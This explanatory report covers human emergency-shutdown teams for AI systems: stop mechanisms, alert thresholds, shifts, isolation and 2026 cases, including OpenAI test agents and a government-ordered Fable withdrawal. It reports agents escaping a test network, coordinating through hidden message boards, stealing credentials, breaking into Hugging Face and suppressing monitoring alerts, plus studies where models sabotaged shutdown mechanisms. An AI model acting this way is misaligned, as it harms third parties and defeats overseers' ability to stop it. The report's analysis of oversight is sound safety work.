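# Human emergency-shutdown teams for AI systems: staffing, shifts, chain of command and isolation

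## What a shutdown team does and how it can fail

An emergency-shutdown team is a group of people on standby with the authority and duty to stop an AI system that has become dangerous. Refineries, railways and nuclear power stations have staffed comparable posts for decades. AI companies have published little about their teams, and most of that dates from 2026, the year when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Whether a team stops a system in time depends on equipment, but also on how long people have been awake, who may give the order, whether a person who stops a harmless system gets into trouble for it, and how closely the team works with those who want the system to keep running.

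### What stopping means

A language model by itself produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it carries out the instructions in that text, such as sending an email or running code. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) points out that people can stop the agent by halting this program, which is ordinary software that they can shut down by ordinary means whatever the model writes.

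A shutdown team has four main ways to intervene. It can end a run, which kills only the process in which the agent is working. It can cut off access to the model for one customer or all of them. It can revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts and services. The model may then keep writing requests, but those accounts and services will refuse them. It can also power down servers, which halts the agent and everything else on those machines. Some commercial tools combine several of these methods. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

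No single button does all of this, partly because the model, the servers and the accounts that the agent uses may belong to three different companies. The European Union's AI Act nonetheless calls for a "stop" button or something similar in high-risk systems. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) sorts the possible stops by level, from hardware up to software and networks, and notes that someone other than the developer may control a given level. Stops at each level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can switch off one chip or the whole building. Broader stops cause more disruption for people who have nothing to do with the incident.

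A halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and someone has to close each of them. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where cutting the power all at once can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent, so operators must bring the plant down in a fixed order.

The difficulty of a shutdown also depends on where the system is running. In Hall's article *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calls a local cutoff technically trivial, a matter of unplugging a cable, and a worldwide one almost impossible. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis similarly say in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) that shutting down a system confined to data centres is fairly straightforward, but that nobody knows whether it is feasible to stop one that has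 spread to personal computers.

An AI agent might resist being shut down. Perez reports that Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Moving the instruction into the system prompt, the developer's standing orders to the model, made most of them more likely to resist. These staged dilemmas show that the behaviour can occur, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. In a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, models resisted shutdown at a rate of about 16%, among the lowest rates for the kinds of misbehaviour tested. Even the lower figure is a good reason not to rely on asking the agent to stop, so the team needs controls that the agent cannot reach.

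### The steps of a stop

If a company leaves an agent working overnight on a test that should keep it inside a closed network, and the agent starts contacting outside machines at three in the morning, six things have to happen.

1. Notice: a monitoring program picks the odd traffic out of a mass of ordinary events and sends an alert.
2. Judge: someone works out whether the alert points to a dangerous agent, a badly configured test or a fault in the monitor.
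3. Decide: someone with stop authority, the right to order or carry out a stop without first asking anyone else, uses it or declines to.
4. Act: someone ends the run, revokes the credentials or cuts the power.
5. Confirm: someone checks that the activity has ceased everywhere, preferably through a source of information that the agent cannot have altered.
6. Restart: later, someone with restart authority, the right to let a stopped system run again, decides that it may.

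Much of a shutdown team's work is finding information. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, whoever orders a stop needs to know where the incident comes from, which measure will halt it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. Reaching the owner probably isn't easy in the middle of the night. The order must also come from the right person. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's.

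Software does some of these steps better than people. Nobody can read every action of a thousand agents, or revoke a hundred credentials as fast as a script. To choose which steps to automate, engineers have long used the framework in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which separates gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The evidence since then, according to *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), suggests that automating the gathering, analysis and action brings more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision. That seems right for shutdown, because deciding well requires knowledge that an automated monitor usually lacks, such as whether tonight's test permits the traffic, or which hospital loses its service if the servers are shut down.

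Monitors can fail even to notice a problem. Axios reports on tests of the automated monitoring that Anthropic, another AI developer, had built around its model Claude Opus 4.6. Of 40 simulated attacks, the monitors missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

An emergency can also develop too fast for people to make the decision. Software sends earthquake alerts without human approval because the ground would start to shake before a scientist could approve them (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*). A default stop is a compromise between human and automatic control. People keep the decision, but the system stops unless somebody acts in time to keep it running. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests to Hall a version built into data-centre chips, which would stop working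 unless they received a message from the authorities every minute. OpenAI's new rules set a similar default for human responders, who should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### False stops, missed stops and the threshold

A shutdown team can fail in two ways. It can stop a system that was not dangerous (a false stop), or it can stop a dangerous system too late or not at all (a missed stop).

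Both occur even with the red button beside an escalator, the simplest case that Perez examines. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its buttons because it worried that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. After the death, the Boston authority ran a campaign to remind riders of the button, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Training alone does not cure the hesitation. Perez cites Flight Safety Foundation figures showing that pilots break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to do so.

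An operator may miss a necessary stop by failing to detect the emergency or by being reluctant to call one. A National Academies Press volume on mine emergencies distinguishes a miner's sensitivity, the ability to detect a real emergency, from bias, the readiness to call one. The two are independent, so better monitoring improves sensitivity but may leave an operator as reluctant to act as before.

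How ready should the operator be? Let p be the probability that the system really is dangerous, L the loss from a missed stop and C the cost of a false stop. If the team stops the system, it pays C only in the cases where the system was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it lets the system run, it pays L in the cases where the system was dangerous, and the expected cost is pL. Stopping is the cheaper choice when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

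p > C/(C + L).

With C = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. If the team stops the system when the probability of danger is exactly 1%, 99 in 100 of those stops would be false, and the team would still be right to make all of them. Waiting until danger is more likely than not makes sense only if the two errors are equally harmful.

Doctors make the same calculation when they must decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) give the probability of disease at which treatment is justified as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, a 10% chance of disease is enough. This is the earlier formula with B in place of L and H in place of C.

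The formula assumes that a stop always works. If stops succeed only half the time, they prevent only half of L on average, and the 1% threshold rises to about 2%. The formula also gives odd results when L is enormous. If L is a million times the cost of a false stop, almost any alert would justify stopping, and the system would hardly ever run. Because a team that stops often will often be wrong, the sensible response is probably to make C small by using narrow stops that people can quickly reverse.

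The earthquake work shows how much a high alert threshold can miss. Minson and colleagues simulated a warning system that had perfect information about the size and location of every earthquake, so the only uncertainty was how strongly the ground would shake at a given spot. The system sent an alert when damaging shaking was more likely than not. For very strong shaking, 63% of the outcomes were missed alerts and 25% were correct alerts, excluding the many small tremors for which the system correctly sent no alert. Weaker earthquakes vastly outnumber strong ones, so the tiny share that caused stronger shaking than expected still produced many missed alerts. Users who could tolerate false alerts did best with a much lower threshold.

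So far, C and L have counted only losses to the organisation or the world, but the operator also faces personal consequences. Suppose managers interrogate anyone who stops a harmless system, and the prospect of this adds 10 to C for her. C is now 11, and her threshold rises to 11/110, or 10%. She will let the system run when an alert carries a 5% chance of disaster, even though everyone else would want her to stop it. Operators are also blamed for missed stops, which encourages them to stop the system, but this happens far less often. At a 5% chance of danger, 19 in 20 stops bring a reprimand, while only 1 in 20 decisions to let the system run leads to blame.

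Some evidence suggests that people decide this way. Djulbegovic and colleagues gave hypothetical cases to 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, and measured how much they would regret treating wrongly and how much they would regret failing to treat. A model that combined the calculation with regret matched their choices better than the calculation alone. This was a small questionnaire study, and its setting was very different from a control room. H2Tools' *Emergency Shutdown Authority Negated*, a record on a hydrogen-safety website, describes a closer case from industry. Operators at a high-risk facility had clear written authority to shut down without anyone's approval, and they confirmed in interviews that they knew this. The operator on duty still did not use it, and an explosion injured people and damaged property. The causes listed in the record include management's failure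 to support the authority and investigations that had undermined it. HPOG's *Willingness to act* (2016), a briefing note on human factors in industry, describes the dilemma behind such hesitation: managers encourage operators to use the shutdown button when lives are in danger, but frequent use costs revenue and causes other problems.

### Duty and isolation

An organisation can keep people available through watch duty or on-call duty. A person on watch duty stays awake at the controls for a whole shift, like an air traffic controller. A person on call can be elsewhere, like a surgeon asleep at home, but must respond to an alert, known as a page, within a set time. Watch duty saves the minutes it takes to wake up, log in and understand the situation. But attention fades when people monitor a process that rarely needs them, as Perez notes, and almost all of a shutdown team's work is of that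 kind. On-call duty avoids the long hours of monitoring by relying on software to detect problems.

Isolation can mean three separate things, and an operator can experience any one without the others. Contact isolation guards against persuasion by the AI by keeping operators from communicating with the system they may have to stop. For example, an operator sees graphs and logs but has no chat window in which the AI could argue with her. Organisational isolation guards against pressure from colleagues by giving operators separate managers, budgets and careers from the people who want the system to run. The head of the product, for example, has no part in deciding an operator's promotion. Social isolation is separation from family, friends or colleagues by place, schedule or secrecy. A night worker who sleeps while her family is awake experiences a mild form of it. Social isolation sometimes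 protects judgement too, but it is often just a by-product of the job, and the burden falls on the operator.

Few AI cases are on record, so most of the evidence on how to run such a team has to come from older occupations. Reactor operators, night air traffic controllers, officers who can destroy a straying rocket, offshore platform managers and missile launch crews rarely have to act, but when they do, they must act quickly and despite pressure. Other groups are relevant because they are isolated. Courts sequester jurors to protect their judgement. Ice and darkness cut off polar winter crews for months, and researchers have studied how this affects them.

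## OpenAI's on-call responders and the Hugging Face incident, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. Agents running on these models escaped from a closed test network, left messages for one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to their test problems. OpenAI staff had several chances to stop them before that. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates these chances, some to the minute, so readers can follow what the staff knew and decided.

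This account comes from OpenAI itself. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent six days on the company's premises for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but they studied the agents rather than the staff. The period they covered also ended on 13 July, six days before the alert that finally led to a stop.

### Missed chances in May and June

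In late May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a package server, an internal store of approved software, as an improvised message board where agents had begun to leave notes. The team also noticed cases of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told or whether it had the authority to order a stop, and the technical report mentions no decision to stop anything.

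The model that later led the attack was in training around this time and could reach both the board and the internet. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that attempts to probe out-of-bounds systems had become more common as the run went on. Failing to stop a system during training when needed may leave it more inclined to misbehave, a kind of damage that has no counterpart in a refinery.

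On Saturday 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and worked out that agents were using the package server to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One plausible explanation is that ExploitGym exists to make models hack, so a responder who finds hacking behind an alert may conclude that the test is working as planned. OpenAI says that on-call staff "advised", which suggests that somebody else could have overruled them, but it has not said who made the decision. Stopping one test would have meant only a delay and some lost computing time, so the threshold for a stop should have been low.

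The responders had also missed that agents had gained administrator rights over the package server the evening before. The agents kept those rights until 5 July.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents accidentally interrupted their own activity when their traffic overloaded the package server and it went down. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, a Sunday, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC (12:50 at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters). This time they found the stolen administrator rights. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours later. Over those two days they also removed a password that many test runs had shared and blocked the route by which agents had become administrators. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

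The response was quick and competent for a server breach, but the agents that had broken in were about to go back to work beside the server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know at the time that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communications mattered. A team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June. In a control room, this would count as a failed handover, because people in the company had information that had not reached those in charge of the response.

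OpenAI has also not said who had the authority to restart the tests on 7 July. Whoever approved the restart seems to have relied on the server repairs. Agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the tests resumed, and they set up a new message board that afternoon.

On 26 August, OpenAI published two slightly different assessments of these weeks. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says they "should have". The blog post seems closer to the truth, at least for 27 June, when responders had already found the message board and traced the network activity to its source.

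### The alert of 19 July

For the next eleven days OpenAI did not detect what the agents were doing, so nobody had a decision to make. The company had a suitable monitor, which reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It used this monitor on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring of these kinds of behaviour while investigating the incident.

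Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI, a customer, contacted the company the next day to find out whether its own data was safe.

The alert that led to a stop came on Sunday 19 July and concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. The table lists the main events from the technical report, with times converted to San Francisco time.

| Time (UTC) | San Francisco | Event |
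|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | 05:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | 07:43 | Agents steal access tokens and read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | 08:59 | Agents take full control of a machine outside their container |
| 16:48 | 09:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | 10:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55, 20 July | 17:55 | Responders delete the administrator account |

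Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stop, and the agents did some of their most serious damage inside OpenAI during that time. They read secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI has not said how its staff spent those hours. They may have been asleep, investigating, or looking for someone who could approve a stop, and each would call for a different remedy.

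The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend. Three dates are weak evidence of a pattern, but agents keep running at weekends, when most employees are off, so rota planners have reason to pay particular attention to the hours when an office is empty.

After deciding to stop the agents, the responders took ten days to finish. In the first hours of 20 July they shut down six groups of processes that agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents were using for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked ExploitGym from running. That day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

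OpenAI then extended the shutdown from the test to the models. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack and locked away the models' weights, the files that contain a trained model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. Staff later discovered one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. A complete list of what was running would have saved some of this time and let staff confirm on the day that every copy had stopped.

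### Two periods of 30 minutes

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out new rules on 18 August, and the two documents of 26 August added details. The procedure for the most serious alerts is as follows.

1. Monitoring software flags concerning activity. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of that moment.
2. If the software finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour of the day or night.
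3. The people who receive the page may end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. If nobody responds within "a short period of time", software will terminate the test. OpenAI was still building this part in August.

OpenAI's post of 18 August, Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) and the later blog post all treat the notification and the response as separate periods, though a reader of the technical report alone could take them for one. In the later blog post, OpenAI counts the responders' 30 minutes from the page. If the notification and the response each take the full 30 minutes, a dangerous agent can run for an hour after the software has flagged it.

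An agent could also misbehave for more than an hour before it is stopped. The hour is counted from when the monitor flags something, so it leaves out any earlier misbehavior. The 30 minutes for notification is a goal that OpenAI may miss, and carrying out a pause takes time, as it did in July. To shorten that last step, OpenAI is developing a tool that would let responders halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or test.

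On 11 July, agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC, and by 05:04 they had posted working credentials on their message board for other agents to use. Even if the software had flagged the theft immediately, the new rules would have allowed the page to arrive as late as 05:08 and the pause as late as 05:38. By then, pausing only the offending run would not have been enough, because agents in other runs could read the same board.

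The larger break-in was slower. Agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 that day and took almost 13 more hours to gain administrator-level control across several of its clusters, or groups of linked machines. A pause of all the tests at 05:38 would have come more than ten hours before that first command. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come by 13:03, well before the theft of the 956 secrets. Pausing within an hour would therefore have been fast enough to prevent most of the harm in July, though not the theft of a password.

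This assumes the alerts would have counted as severe. The 19 July alert came from a network security tool, while OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning and actions. The company is still drawing up a common severity scale for both kinds of signal.

### What the rule changes for a responder

The 30-minute rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June, mainly because it changes the question responders must answer rather than how fast they act. The responders that day asked whether the agents' behaviour required a stop, and concluded that it did not. Under the new rule, they would have had to ask whether the alert was false. They had found real agents scanning a real network, so the alert was clearly not false, and they would have had to pause the run even if they thought the activity was harmless.

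The rule also protects the person who applies it. A responder who had stopped the test on 27 June on her own judgement might have had to defend the decision to its researchers. Under the rule, a responder can point out that she had half an hour, could not rule out a problem and did what the company expects. That removes some of the personal risk that makes operators hesitate.

The rule leads to more false stops, because it is hard to establish anything conclusively in 30 minutes, especially about agents whose assigned task is to break into computers. Staff can easily rerun a short test, but pausing a large training run costs much more. The August documents do not give the number of pages the monitors send or the share that are false. If that share is high, responders will come under pressure to find that alerts are false, and they may start to accept weaker evidence as conclusive.

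OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Small detectors check every piece of text that a model produces and pass anything suspicious to larger programs, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI requires this monitoring during tests and reinforcement learning (a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task) if the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July attack. Since 7 August the requirement has also covered every other use of tools by Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI was then preparing for release.

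Alongside the new rules, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks because of the July attack and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Forlini describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the largest planned training run and many tasks involving Astra or cybersecurity stayed on hold afterwards and could resume only after meeting a stricter security standard.

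### The stop that took two and a half hours

Staff soon had to use the new arrangement. On 20 September, another Sunday, an agent in a training run found a gap in the network controls and began sending questions to a chatbot on the public internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

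The monitoring worked well. Twelve minutes is well within the 30-minute goal, and someone was awake and answering on a Sunday. The stop failed, and so did the 30-minute rule meant to catch such a case. If the alert belonged to the most severe class, the responders should have paused the run within 30 minutes of the page, but they took about five times as long.

Stan does not explain what the staff did in the meantime. In any arrangement of this kind, a person who expects the software to stop a run may acknowledge the alert and do nothing more. Someone then has to check that the run has ended, and OpenAI's published rules do not assign that job to anyone.

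The agent did little harm this time, but OpenAI reacted more strongly than it had in July. It paused all training, tests and tool use of its most capable models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI had to validate its fixes and complete further tests in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards before it could restart. The company also abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run. By September, its standard for a restart was considerably stricter than on 7 July, when it had let the same kind of agents resume once the server was repaired.

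### Plans for automatic shutdown

OpenAI intends eventually to stop relying on paged staff. Its blog post of 26 August describes a plan for graded responses to misbehaviour, with "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal. Rocket ranges have already partly automated shutdown, using computers that can destroy a straying rocket without a human command.

The July timeline gives the strongest reason for an automatic stop, because agents that can steal and share a password in 26 minutes will often finish before a person on call can step in. An automatic stop also works the same way on a Sunday morning as on a Tuesday afternoon, and it doesn't depend on someone being willing to annoy a colleague.

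The September failure is a reason for caution, though it counts more against that particular mechanism than against automatic stops in general. A deeper problem is that an automatic stop and a human responder may depend on the same alert. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) relates that, according to California's attorney general, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that can do this defeats both the automatic stop and the responder. A faster shutdown would not help, and the company would need an independent source of information about the agents that they cannot reach.

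OpenAI plans a default stop that would terminate tests when nobody answers a page. Tests are a sensible place to begin with automatic stops, because little is lost when software ends a harmless test.

### Congress and California

In August, Democratic Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui asked OpenAI for more information about the attack. OpenAI replied that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). A bill then before the House, the AI Kill Switch Act, would allow the government to order such a shutdown. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that the process still depended on people.

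OpenAI did not hand over the logs of the attack, and in a letter of 2 September Casar (2026) called its response insufficient. He noted that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through the message board, about 700 of them had taken part in the attack, and none had alerted a human. He also complained that OpenAI had let its tests continue after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. This is fair for June, but in July OpenAI did pause the tests, though only long enough to repair the server.

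In the letter, Casar repeated several questions that matter for a shutdown team. He asked how often models had gained unauthorised access to the internet from training or tests, and how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised limits. Without these figures, nobody can say how often a team should expect to be paged. He also asked about reports, which OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied, that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests.

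California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from those practices. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The early warnings make that hard to dismiss, although an escape from the test network was easier to foresee than an attack on Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

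### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has disclosed more about its alerts than about its on-call team, and has not published the team's size, the length of a shift or how often each person is on call. These details determine whether the 30-minute rule is realistic. Someone who is on call one week in eight and is rarely paged can be expected to think clearly at five in the morning, but someone who has already answered three false alerts that night probably cannot.

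OpenAI has also not described the reporting line. The pages go to safety, security and research staff. The researchers may want the run to continue, or have colleagues who do, but their knowledge is useful because they can often tell a broken test from a dangerous agent. OpenAI has not said whose view prevails if a security engineer wants to pause a run and a researcher is sure that the alert is false. The rule's wording favours the engineer, since a disputed alert is hardly a conclusive false positive, but a junior engineer might not insist on that against a senior researcher.

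OpenAI has promised to settle some of this in a protocol on decision rights, which will state who may pause or terminate an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. In August the company described the protocol as still to come. Two bodies sit above the responders: a Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety and security. Neither has a published role in answering a page. Responsibilities were also changing in July, the month of the attack, when OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team that had been responsible for its main safety framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

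The authority to restart a model needs the most work. On 20 July, one day before it disclosed its part in the attack, OpenAI revealed that it had paused internal use of another model that had got around its restrictions, and had restored access some weeks later with new monitoring. It tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, objects that the company restored access without a formal standard for resuming. The objection seems right, because a company that chooses its restart test after the stop, while researchers are waiting to get back to work, will be tempted to choose one that the model can pass.

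OpenAI's arrangement does not show how Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta staff the same work. Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests, and Greg Casar wrote to its chief executive too. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published by his office, he complains that Anthropic withheld its logs and did not fully answer most of his questions. The unanswered questions included how often a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container in the past year. They also included which of Anthropic's own systems a compromised model could reach, which an on-call responder would need to know before deciding how much to switch off.

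## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the laws on stopping AI

In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. Officials feared that people would misuse the models, but nobody claimed that the models had escaped or disobeyed anyone. Anthropic's staff had to carry out a shutdown that the company opposed, and then persuade the government to let them restart the models.

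Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners, who use it to defend computer systems. It released Fable to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous.

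### The order of 12 June

On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Washington time, according to a source at the company, the government called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details.

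Fable was still online when the 90 minutes ran out. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on President Trump's instructions, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to expect a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei called back that night after realising that the models would have to go offline altogether. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., about nine hours after the phone call and four and a half hours after the written order.

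An on-call engineer could not safely have acted on the phone call alone, since anyone can claim to speak for the government. But a team that insists on a letter may lose hours in a real emergency. A company can settle much of this in advance by agreeing which officials may call, which number to ring back, and who decides whether to obey a demand that may have no legal force yet.

The order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic could block individual accounts but could not tell which ones to block, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

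Three days after the order, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls might keep some of the researchers needed to fix the problem from accessing the model. A stop order should exempt the staff who have to investigate.

The order's scope was awkward because officials had no statute for stopping an AI model and used export controls instead. These controls govern what American companies may send abroad, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public notice. Rozenshtein says the government had never before used these controls to restrict access to an AI model.

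It is doubtful that export controls apply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send prompts and receive answers but never see the model's weights or code. Regulators have traditionally treated such cloud computing as a service rather than an export. The letter also cited a rule on military-intelligence users in specified countries, although the order covered foreigners from every country. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Staff cannot settle such legal questions on a Friday evening, and Anthropic complied but said publicly that it disagreed.

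### Whether the stop was justified

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

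The administration objected partly to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic initially took the position that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, described the danger as much graver than Anthropic did. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

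On the published evidence, this looks like a false stop, or close to one. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outside security experts also told the government that other leading models had the same weakness. The government says it ran its own tests, and the results might support the stop. Even so, it chose a very disruptive one. Fable already sent some suspicious requests to a weaker model, and sending more requests there for a few days would probably have reduced the risk with far less disruption to the hundreds of millions of people who had access.

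### How access returned

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's undersecretary for export controls, told a House committee that the department's stop order had undergone no interagency review and required none (S&P Global, 2026). Lifting the order involved many more people. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they had to satisfy the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Both rejected the company's first changes, a US official told Axios, and the heads of various agencies then gave their approval one by one.

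It makes sense for a stop to be easier to order than a restart. But in June, nobody had decided in advance what a restart would require. The order did not describe the danger specifically, so Anthropic's engineers had to find out what would count as a repair while the models were down.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he kept the right to change the list at any time. The public still could not use Fable. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

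The main evidence for the restart was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. The classifier addressed one known fault but could not show that the model had no others. Anthropic says making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so requiring complete resistance before a restart would probably have kept Fable offline permanently.

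Restoring access for the selected partners first was sensible because they were few and known, and officials could withdraw their access again with little disruption. A shutdown team could restart an agent the same way, giving it a few tasks and restricted credentials before restoring its full access.

The episode also led Anthropic to create a team that watches the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The company is drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. The announcement does not include the team's size or shifts, or whether its members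 may withdraw a model themselves.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

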